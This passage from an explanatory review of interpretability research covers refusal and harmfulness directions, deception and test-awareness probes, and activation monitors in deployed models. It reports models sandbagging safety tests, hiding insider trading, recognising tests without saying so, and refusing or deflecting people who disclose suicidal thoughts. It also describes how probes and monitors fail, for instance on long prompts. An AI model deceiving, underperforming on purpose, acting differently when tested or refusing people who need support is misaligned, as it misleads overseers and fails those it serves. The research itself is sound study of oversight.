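The two signals also seem to arise at different stages of training. A base model has learned to predict text but hasn't yet been trained as an assistant. Weng and colleagues compared 18 base models, with 1 to 27 billion parameters, to their chat versions. Probes could already detect harmfulness in the base models, and the further training didn't systematically improve the probes. The post *harmfulness directions in olmo* reports that directions taken late in the first stage of training could steer the finished chat model, though only modestly.

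To measure refusal, Weng and colleagues converted the activation into next-token probabilities before and after each component added its output, and calculated the change in

ln [*P*(refusing words) / *P*(complying words)].

They then subtracted the average change for harmless requests from the average for harmful ones. The MLPs' total contribution rose with further training in all 18 pairs. The last quarter of the layers supplied 23 per cent of the positive contributions in the median base model, close to the 25 per cent expected from an even spread, and 64 per cent in the median chat model.

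A measure based on words will probably miss early steps towards a refusal that the output stage can't yet read. That could explain a late peak, but not why base models lack the peak. Only the chat models received the chat template, so the prompts differed too. In six pairs tested on the same input, the increase in strength remained, but the depth at which it occurred varied.

In six models that can reason before answering, harmfulness stayed readable throughout the reasoning, while the MLPs' contribution to refusal stayed weak. That contribution then jumped at the start of the answer, to a median of 16.8 on the logarithmic scale above. Weng and colleagues also changed the outputs of earlier attention blocks, which shifted the model's support for refusal. Resetting the later MLP outputs to their original values removed much of that shift, so the attention blocks seem to act through the later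 MLPs.

Judgement and refusal are more separate in some models than in others. Reblitz-Richardson removed the refusal direction from two chat models and tested their moral judgements. In OLMo-3 7B, accuracy was about the same with and without the direction (0.73 and 0.75). In Llama 3.1 8B, it fell from 0.75 to 0.60, while removing random directions left it at 0.75. Moral judgement is broader than judging whether a request could cause harm, but the Llama result is evidence that the refusal direction does more than trigger refusing words in at least one model.

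### A detector built on the harmfulness signal

A model's harmfulness signal might make a useful detector if it is sometimes right when the model's behaviour is wrong. Zhao and colleagues built a detector called Latent Guard, which classifies a request by the cluster its activation falls in. They compared it with Llama Guard 3 8B, a separate language model trained to classify unsafe content. The comparison used requests the chat models had handled wrongly, including harmful ones they had answered and harmless ones they had refused.

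Zhao and colleagues say that Latent Guard performs comparably to Llama Guard and sometimes better. The largest gap they report is for persuasively worded harmful requests, where Latent Guard, using Qwen2's activations, classified 75 per cent correctly and Llama Guard 17.8 per cent.

Accuracy on harmful requests alone means little, because a detector that flags everything would score 100 per cent. Latent Guard also did particularly well on harmless requests that the models had refused, so a low threshold is a less likely explanation for its accuracy on harmful ones. It still missed a quarter of the persuasive requests. The test cases also favour finding a gap between signal and behaviour, because they include only requests on which the chat models' own decisions were wrong.

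A detector, like a brain-computer interface, works as long as its signal is reliable in practice, whether or not the model uses that signal to produce a refusal.

### Replies to people who disclose suicidal thoughts

People who describe suicidal thoughts to a model are usually asking for support, though their messages may share many words with requests the model should refuse. *Risk and Refusal* (Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues, 2026) tested how eight models reply to such messages, using about 3,200 social media posts from three collections. Another language model classified the replies. Explicit refusals state that the model can't or won't help. A broader category, "any refusal", also includes replies that only send the person elsewhere or offer generic sympathy.

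Most of the models rarely refused. By the broader measure, Phi-4-mini refused in 21 to 28 per cent of cases and Llama 3.1 8B in 10 to 19 per cent.

Goel and colleagues then computed a refusal direction from 255 harmful and 255 harmless instructions, after removing the five that mentioned suicide or self-harm. They measured each post's component along this direction at the last token of the prompt, halfway through the model's layers. This component predicted explicit refusals of the posts with an AUROC of 0.88 to 0.93 in Llama and 0.73 to 0.90 in Phi-4-mini. For refusals of any kind, the AUROC was lower, 0.84 to 0.89 in Llama and 0.68 to 0.77 in Phi-4-mini. The other models refused too few posts for a proper test. In GPT-OSS-20B, the AUROC was 0.83 on one collection and 0.49, about chance, on another, with only about 20 refusals in each.

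So a direction fitted without any such posts predicts refusals of them, at least in two models. A test for a shared variable requires this kind of generalisation across conditions.

For the causal tests, Goel and colleagues took every post that one of these two models had refused and added an equal number that it had engaged with. The table shows the results for the Reddit posts. The figures for other failures to engage are the figures for any refusal minus those for explicit refusal.

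| Intervention | Phi-4-mini: explicit refusal | Phi-4-mini: other failure to engage | Llama: explicit refusal | Llama: other failure to engage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.7% | 15.6% | 18.6% | 15.4% |
| Refusal direction removed | 0.5% | 18.1% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| Random direction removed | 17.2% | 14.2% | 15.2% | 15.7% |

Explicit refusals of these posts depend on the generic direction in both models. Vague replies that failed to engage disappeared in Llama but not in Phi-4-mini, where some explicit refusals may have turned into vague replies. With a direction from a later layer of Phi-4-mini, the vague replies fell to 9 per cent. The share of refusals that depend on the direction therefore varies with what counts as a refusal, and searching only for phrases such as "I can't help" would have missed the difference between the models.

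Goel and colleagues also tested prompts containing a response protocol written with clinicians. The protocol lowered both refusals and the activations' component along the refusal direction. In Phi-4-mini, subtracting the same amount from that component without the protocol cut refusals of the Reddit posts from 35 to 15 per cent. Adding it back with the protocol in place raised them from 2 to 11 per cent. Shifting the activations by the same distance in a random direction had little effect. In Llama, adding the component back had no effect. Subtracting it more than halved refusals, but a random shift reduced explicit refusals almost as much, so Llama's response to the protocol probably involves changes other than the one along the refusal direction.

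A second automated judge checked each reply for 29 faults, such as missing signs of danger or giving wrong information about sources of help. On the Reddit posts, removing the refusal direction reduced refusals but raised the share of replies with at least one fault from 45 to 71 per cent in Phi-4-mini and from 48 to 72 per cent in Llama. With the protocol, the share was about 3 per cent in both models. When Goel and colleagues kept the protocol but restored some of Phi-4-mini's refusals, that model's share rose only to 4 per cent. Whether a model engages and how well it replies seem to depend largely on different things.

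Removing the direction also reduced the share of replies that named the risk of suicide, from 50 to 38 per cent in Phi-4-mini and from 74 to 53 per cent in Llama. Since the direction was derived from harmful and harmless instructions, it may carry some information about danger as well as refusal. Alternatively, the share may have fallen because many of the lost refusals had named the risk.

### Stimulus and choice

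The mismatched requests used by Zhao and colleagues serve the same purpose as error trials in the decision experiments, where the choice doesn't match the stimulus. The results from Zhao and colleagues resemble those of Zaidel and colleagues, who found one brain area that mainly followed the sensory input and another that mainly followed the monkey's choice.

In the experiment by Viswanathan and colleagues, monkeys judged whether two numbers were the same before they knew which movement would report the answer, so the judgement couldn't be a plan to move. Similarly, when a model is asked "could this cause harm?", reversing the usual link between harm and refusing words helps separate its judgement from a plan to refuse. But the monkeys did one task throughout, while the added question gives the model a new task. A direction that changes the model's answer may not be what it relies on when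 it isn't asked that question.

The parallel is also weaker because choice probability requires a fixed stimulus, and Zhao and colleagues didn't use one. The harmful requests that were answered differed from those that were refused, and may have been milder or less clearly worded. Repeating a single prompt wouldn't help, because the activations before the reply would be the same each time. Phi-4-mini had initially refused half the Reddit posts in its causal test, but in a second run without any intervention it refused only 35 per cent of all the posts. Unless the judge was inconsistent, at least 30 per cent of the original refusals therefore didn't recur, and no probe on the prompt could have predicted which ones.

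Feedback is less of a problem here than in visual cortex. Each token's activations depend only on that token and earlier ones, so the activation at the end of a request cannot contain a copy of a refusal decision made later, at the closing tokens. It could still contain an early prediction of a refusal.

The largest difference is in the stimulus. The experimenter sets the direction of the dots, which determines which choices are errors. People decide which requests count as harmful, so some of a model's apparent errors may be disagreements about the label. A disclosure of suicidal thoughts is a harmless request from a person who may be in danger, so a high harmfulness score could be a correct response to the danger or a mistake about the request. Goel and colleagues say their results don't establish that the models mistake such messages for harmful requests. A researcher could begin to test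 this by reading the harmfulness direction at the end of each post, but would first have to separate danger to the person from harmfulness of the request.

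## Probes for deception and test awareness used as monitors

A monitor scores a model's activations while people use the model and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. Like Zhao and colleagues' harmfulness detector, it can work whether or not the signal it measures affects the model's behavior.

A monitor has to raise few false alarms, because nearly all ordinary use is harmless. It also has to work on cases that may differ from the examples used to fit it, so it still matters whether a property is one variable or several. If two kinds of deception leave different signals, a probe fitted on one may miss the other.

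### Honest and dishonest instructions

The best-known deception probe, from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025), is meant to detect the intention to deceive, not false statements as such. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes the method. The training data are simple facts, such as that the blue whale is the largest mammal. Each fact appears twice as the model's reply, once after an instruction to pretend to be an honest person and once after an instruction to pretend to be a deceptive one. The researchers insert the reply, so its words are the same in both cases. A linear classifier then learns to tell from the activations which instruction the model received. The researchers leave out the last five tokens of the reply, so the classifier can't simply learn whether the statement turns out to be true.

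Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested the probe on replies in which a model concealed insider trading or deliberately did badly on a safety test (sandbagging). Its AUROC was above 0.96, which is impressive generalisation from statements about blue whales to insider trading. But the probe also gave high scores to some honest replies, and in later tests, probes of this type often flagged fiction and role-play. These probes may partly detect the difference between stating facts and making things up.

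### Ten sets of deceptive replies

Natarajan and colleagues fitted the same kind of probe to Gemma 2 9B and tested it on ten sets of honest and deceptive replies. They also fitted probes using instructions about specific kinds of deception, such as concealment, bluffing or lying under pressure. The table shows the AUROC for five of the sets.

| Deceptive replies in the test set | General probe | Best of the specific probes |
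|---|---|---|
| Lies that the prompt asks for, in a game | 0.984 | 0.985 |
| Disinformation | 0.842 | 0.901 |
| Lies about known facts, kept up in later answers | 0.565 | 0.727 |
| Sandbagging | 0.518 | 0.657 |
| Lies about known facts, under pressure | 0.374 | 0.697 |

The general probe was almost useless for detecting sandbagging, although Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had reported excellent results for it. Natarajan and colleagues tested it on new replies generated by Gemma, so the two results come from different data. Still, anyone who had chosen the probe for its original score would have badly overestimated how well it would work here.

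The general probe did worse than guessing on lies about known facts told under pressure. In one case, Gemma was prompted to act as a Boeing spokesperson and protect the company's reputation, even by leaving things out. A customer then asked whether Boeing had known about software faults before two crashes. Gemma answered truthfully, but the general probe flagged the answer as deceptive. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the probe may respond to replies that don't fit the role. A probe fitted with instructions about outright lies classified the same answer correctly.

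The figures in the last column of the table are somewhat too high, because Natarajan and colleagues chose the best probe for each set after seeing its results. When they chose a probe using half of the examples, it was also the best of 16 on the other half in 45 per cent of cases, against about 6 per cent by chance. The match between probe and type of deception is therefore real but unreliable. If a researcher must choose one probe for all ten sets in advance, the average AUROC rises only from 0.689 to 0.721.

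Natarajan and colleagues also fitted 2,000 probes with different instructions, facts, layers and tokens. The choice of instructions explained 71 per cent of the differences in performance, and the choice of facts only 2.5 per cent. This does not justify their conclusion that the probes detect intent and not content. The probes are trained to tell the instructions apart, so changing the instructions changes the labels. The choice of instructions would therefore matter a great deal whether the probes had found an intention or only a trace of the instructions' wording.

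Probes fitted on examples from the test sets did far better, with an AUROC of at least 0.993 on nine of the ten. In those nine sets, some direction separates honest from deceptive replies almost perfectly, but a direction that works for one set often fails on another. Either different kinds of deception leave different signals, or each probe relies on quirks of its own set. High accuracy within a set fits both explanations, and only testing whether probes generalise across conditions can begin to distinguish them.

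Counting the directions that encode deception doesn't help much. In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) detected deceptive arguments with more than 90 per cent accuracy in their best models. They then repeatedly removed the probe's direction from the activations and fitted a new probe. The number of directions they found ranged from 20 in a model with 3 billion parameters to nearly 100 in larger ones.

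A single variable can produce several such directions. In the earlier example with two units, the best probe has weights (1, −0.9). Removing that direction leaves the direction (0.9, 1), which still gives weight to the first unit, the only one whose average differs between the classes. This second direction separates the classes with an AUROC of 0.63, so a researcher would count two directions for one variable.

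### Which replies are deceptive

All these figures depend on labels. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue that researchers don't yet have examples they can label with confidence for strategic deception, the kind that worries them most. In strategic deception, a system systematically tries to cause a false belief to achieve something.

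Misleading behaviour can arise without any grasp of what the other party believes. A dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play in the garden may just have learned that whining works. A model trained to give wrong answers to users called Alice may likewise have learned to do so without representing what Alice believes. To find out, researchers would have to vary the situation, for example by making the other party openly sceptical, and see whether the behaviour adapts.

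Role-play causes a different problem, because a lie told in character may not be an attempt to deceive. In one prompt from MASK, an honesty benchmark, the model is a secret service agent and the President asks whether there has been a breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro replied that everything was secure, but wrote the reply as a scene that described the agent's posture and tone of voice. MASK labels this reply dishonest, yet a novelist who writes a lying character isn't trying to fool the reader. The insider trading test has a similar weakness, because the model plays a trading bot called Alpha.

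A prompt can also change what a model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company, it continued to identify itself as Qwen under ordinary questioning. They think the prompt changed its belief about itself, which would make "I am Qwen" an honest mistake. After MASK prompts, by contrast, Gemini nearly always dropped the role when they told it to stop role-playing.

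Using the model's written reasoning to label replies as honest or deceptive avoids some of this ambiguity, since a model sometimes states that it intends to deceive. But this method labels a deceptive reply as honest if the reasoning doesn't mention the deception, so a probe that detected only written mentions of deception would get a perfect score. Smith and colleagues also consider a broader target, statements that the model believes to be false. Such statements are easier to produce, but it is still unclear whether lines the model speaks while playing a role should count.

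The objection matters less when a company only wants to know whether its assistant contradicts the documents it was given, because the contradiction can serve as the label whatever the model intended. The objection is serious for monitors of strategic deception, because the available tests may consist mostly of other behavior.

Suppose a probe catches 99 per cent of lies that a prompt asks for (type A) and 40 per cent of strategic lies (type B). Its recall, the share of all lies that it catches, depends on the share *p* that belong to type A:

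recall = 0.99*p* + 0.40(1 − *p*).

The same probe has a recall of 93 per cent if nine tenths of the lies in the test set are type A and the rest are strategic, about 70 per cent if the two types are equally common, and 40 per cent if all the lies are strategic. A researcher who can't tell the types apart can't predict the probe's recall in use.

### High scores from an untrained network

A probe can also do well on a test for reasons unrelated to the property it is meant to detect. Researchers found a clear example when they tracked harmfulness directions across 39 stages of OLMo 3 7B's training. They calculated the mean difference between ordinary instructions, used as the harmless class, and each of seven kinds of harm, including violence, hate speech, financial crime and privacy violations.

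On new prompts from the same sources, the AUROC was very high even before the network was trained, when its weights were still random. A random network can't have a concept of harm, but it does turn different words into different numbers, so a direction can separate two sets of prompts that use different vocabulary.

Rephrasing the test prompts lowered some of the early scores from about 0.9 to between 0.6 and 0.8, but scores for violence and privacy stayed near the maximum. The early scores fell close to chance only when the harmless prompts were copies of the harmful ones, with the same sentence structure but the harmful content replaced. When the researchers rephrased those copies, the early scores rose again, so sentence structure had also contributed to the scores. Researchers could apply the same check to any language model probe, because whatever AUROC it reaches on an untrained copy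 of the network can't come from anything the model has learned.

The seven directions never merged into one. Those for violence, drugs, financial crime and other non-violent crime stayed close together throughout training, while the privacy direction remained apart from the rest, even in the finished chat model. Some of this pattern was present before training, so vocabulary probably explains part of it. A monitor fitted on harm in general may still miss more privacy violations than threats of violence, though the researchers didn't test its recall for each kind of harm on matched prompts.

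### Recognising a test

Safety tests are informative only if models behave the same way in tests and in ordinary use. Researchers could use a probe for test awareness to detect when a model has recognised a test without mentioning it. Nguyen and colleagues fitted such probes to Llama 3.3 70B, and the best had an AUROC of 0.829. One of their probes classified all the prompts from an insider trading test and 94 per cent of those from a sandbagging test as tests. If the model represents these scenarios as artificial, that supports the doubts about role-play.

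The probe may instead detect the format of benchmark questions. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) tested this in Llama 3.1 8B by separating a prompt's purpose from its format. A standard probe was trained to tell benchmark questions from ordinary requests. A second probe was also trained on test prompts in conversational form and ordinary requests rewritten as benchmark questions. The table shows how often each probe classified a prompt as a test.

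| Probe | Benchmark questions | Conversational test prompts | Ordinary requests | Ordinary requests in benchmark format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 98.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 94.5% |
| Fitted on all four groups | 98.5% | 100.0% | 0.0% | 7.2% |

The standard probe had clearly learned the format. Devbunova concludes that the second probe learned the purpose, but this is less certain. All the ordinary requests, rewritten or not, came from one collection of chatbot conversations, and none of the test prompts did, so the probe could have learned to recognise the subjects people raise in that collection. It also failed to classify any of 920 prompts from two benchmarks of harmful requests as tests.

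A probe's score may also be only weakly related to statements about being tested in a model's output. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, calculated a direction from pairs of prompts, one telling the model it was talking to a real user and the other telling it that it was talking to an AI evaluator. In all six models they studied, the score at the best layer separated real conversations from MASK prompts with an AUROC above 0.7. But across 1,000 MASK prompts, the score's correlation with statements about being tested stayed below 0.19, and in four of the models it was no higher than for random directions.

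This is weaker evidence of a mismatch than it seems, because at least 94 per cent of the replies contained no such statement, leaving little to predict. The best probe in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) also did poorly, with a median AUROC of 0.661 across four benchmarks. Directions from contrasting prompts had medians between 0.45 and 0.56. One of them reached 0.931 on one benchmark but was below chance on another, so testing it only on the first would have made it look excellent.

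### Steering test awareness

Heidari and colleagues found that steering towards "evaluation" made models mention tests more often, although the probe had barely predicted such remarks. The added vectors were large, up to the average length of an activation, and at some settings one model returned empty replies. Steering can promote certain words, as with Kazei's opening "As", even if the unsteered model doesn't choose them through the same mechanism.

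Nguyen and colleagues tried to undo sandbagging by changing Llama's test awareness. Instructions to underperform had lowered the model's accuracy on questions about hazardous knowledge from 58.6 to 15.6 per cent. Steering with the probes recovered less than 5 per cent of the loss. The best sparse autoencoder feature recovered 25 per cent, little more than the 22 per cent recovered by an irrelevant feature for Japanese emoticons. Adding a sentence to the prompt that suggested real deployment recovered 83 per cent. The model was underperforming because the prompt told it to, so its behaviour may never have depended on whether it recognised a test.

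Abdelnabi and Salem (2025), in *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models*, found larger effects. They fitted a probe to distinguish passages in which a model's written reasoning raised the possibility of a test from other passages. The probe was 93 to 95 per cent accurate in three models. This is easier than detecting awareness that a model does not put in writing, because the model was writing about tests at the time. In one of the models, accuracy fell to about 71 per cent at the last token before the reply.

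They then edited the models' weights along the probe's direction and asked the models to do harmful things, such as forging a transcript from a real university. The table shows how often the models complied.

| Model | Unedited | Edited towards "not a test" | Edited towards "test" |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ 32B | 36% | 29% | 56% |
| Qwen3 32B | 20% | 42% | 22% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 32B | 12% | 9% | 28% |

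Reducing test awareness made Qwen3 more compliant and the other two models slightly less compliant. Researchers could therefore use a monitor for test awareness to decide when to distrust a result, but not to predict whether the model would behave better or worse in ordinary use. The edits may also have changed more than test awareness, because both made Qwen3 more compliant when the requests named an invented university.

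### False alarms when deception is rare

Even an accurate monitor raises mostly false alarms if the behaviour it is meant to detect is rare enough. Suppose one reply in 10,000 is deceptive, and a probe catches 95 per cent of deceptive replies and flags 1 per cent of honest ones. In a million replies, the probe would catch 95 of the 100 deceptive ones and also flag 9,999 of the 999,900 honest ones. Fewer than 1 in 100 of its 10,094 alarms would be correct.

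For half the alarms to be correct, the probe could flag only about 1 honest reply in 10,500. AUROC is a poor guide to performance at such strict thresholds. If the scores for honest and deceptive replies are normally distributed with equal spread, a probe with an AUROC of 0.95 catches only half the deceptive replies when it flags 1 per cent of the honest ones. Catching 95 per cent at the same false-positive rate requires an AUROC of about 0.998.

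The alarms are still useful, because a flagged reply is nearly a hundred times as likely to be deceptive as a random one. A slower and more expensive check can examine the flagged replies, about 10,000 instead of a million. If it flags 90 per cent of the deceptive replies among these and 1 per cent of the honest ones, 46 per cent of the replies it flags are deceptive. This assumes that the two checks make unrelated mistakes, but the second may well wrongly flag the same honest replies as the probe.

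### Probes in production

Google DeepMind uses probes to detect misuse in publicly available versions of Gemini. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiments behind these probes, which used requests for help with cyberattacks. The probes read the user's prompt, so they look for harmful requests, not deception by the model. Running a probe takes less than a ten-thousandth of the computation needed for a language model to classify the prompt, because Gemini has already computed the activations.

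The main difficulty was that Kramár and colleagues fitted the probes on short prompts, but users can submit whole codebases. A simple linear probe scores every token and averages the scores. If a harmful request has 500 tokens that score 4 each, its average is 4. If the same request appears among 899,500 tokens of code that score −1 each, the average falls to −0.997, almost the same as the code alone would score.

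Using the highest token score instead keeps the request detectable, but gives harmless text more chances to trigger an alarm. If each token independently has a one-in-a-million chance of scoring too high, a harmless prompt of 900,000 tokens will trigger a false alarm 59 per cent of the time. Kramár and colleagues' results show both problems.

| How the probe combines tokens | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Ordinary long prompts flagged |
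|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Sum of the highest scores from 20 learned scorers | 9.5% | 0.0% | 82.1% |
| Highest weighted average of ten neighbouring tokens | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |

The simple probe would have looked acceptable if tested only on short prompts. The last design, which Kramár and colleagues chose for further experiments, handled long prompts well even though its training data contained none. It still missed 26 per cent of attacks that developed over several turns of a conversation.

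The threshold was set by weighting false alarms on ordinary prompts ten times as heavily as missed attacks. False alarms on legitimate security questions, which closely resemble attacks, were weighted less than missed attacks. The chosen probe flagged 0.7 per cent of ordinary short prompts. If one prompt in 10,000 were an attack, only about 1 in 78 of the probe's alarms on short prompts would be correct.

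Kramár and colleagues therefore tested the probe in combination with a language model. They used the probe's classification when its score was very high or very low, and had the language model classify the prompts in between. With Gemini 2.5 Flash classifying about 8 per cent of the prompts, the combination made fewer weighted errors than either classifier alone, although the margins of error overlap.

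Another reason for Anthropic to monitor activations is that reading a model's outputs and written reasoning may catch fewer problems as models do more of their thinking without writing it down (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. Anthropic now runs production monitors based on tools that translate internal activity into text, but Lindsey's team doesn't consider the tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

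*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes one such tool. One language model turns an activation into a description, and another tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards accurate reconstruction, so it needs no labelled examples of deception or test awareness. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions revealed cases in which the model had apparently recognised a test without saying so. But training doesn't directly reward faithful descriptions, so a plausible description can still be wrong. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their audit findings with independent methods, which would be much harder to do for a monitor that runs on every conversation in real time.
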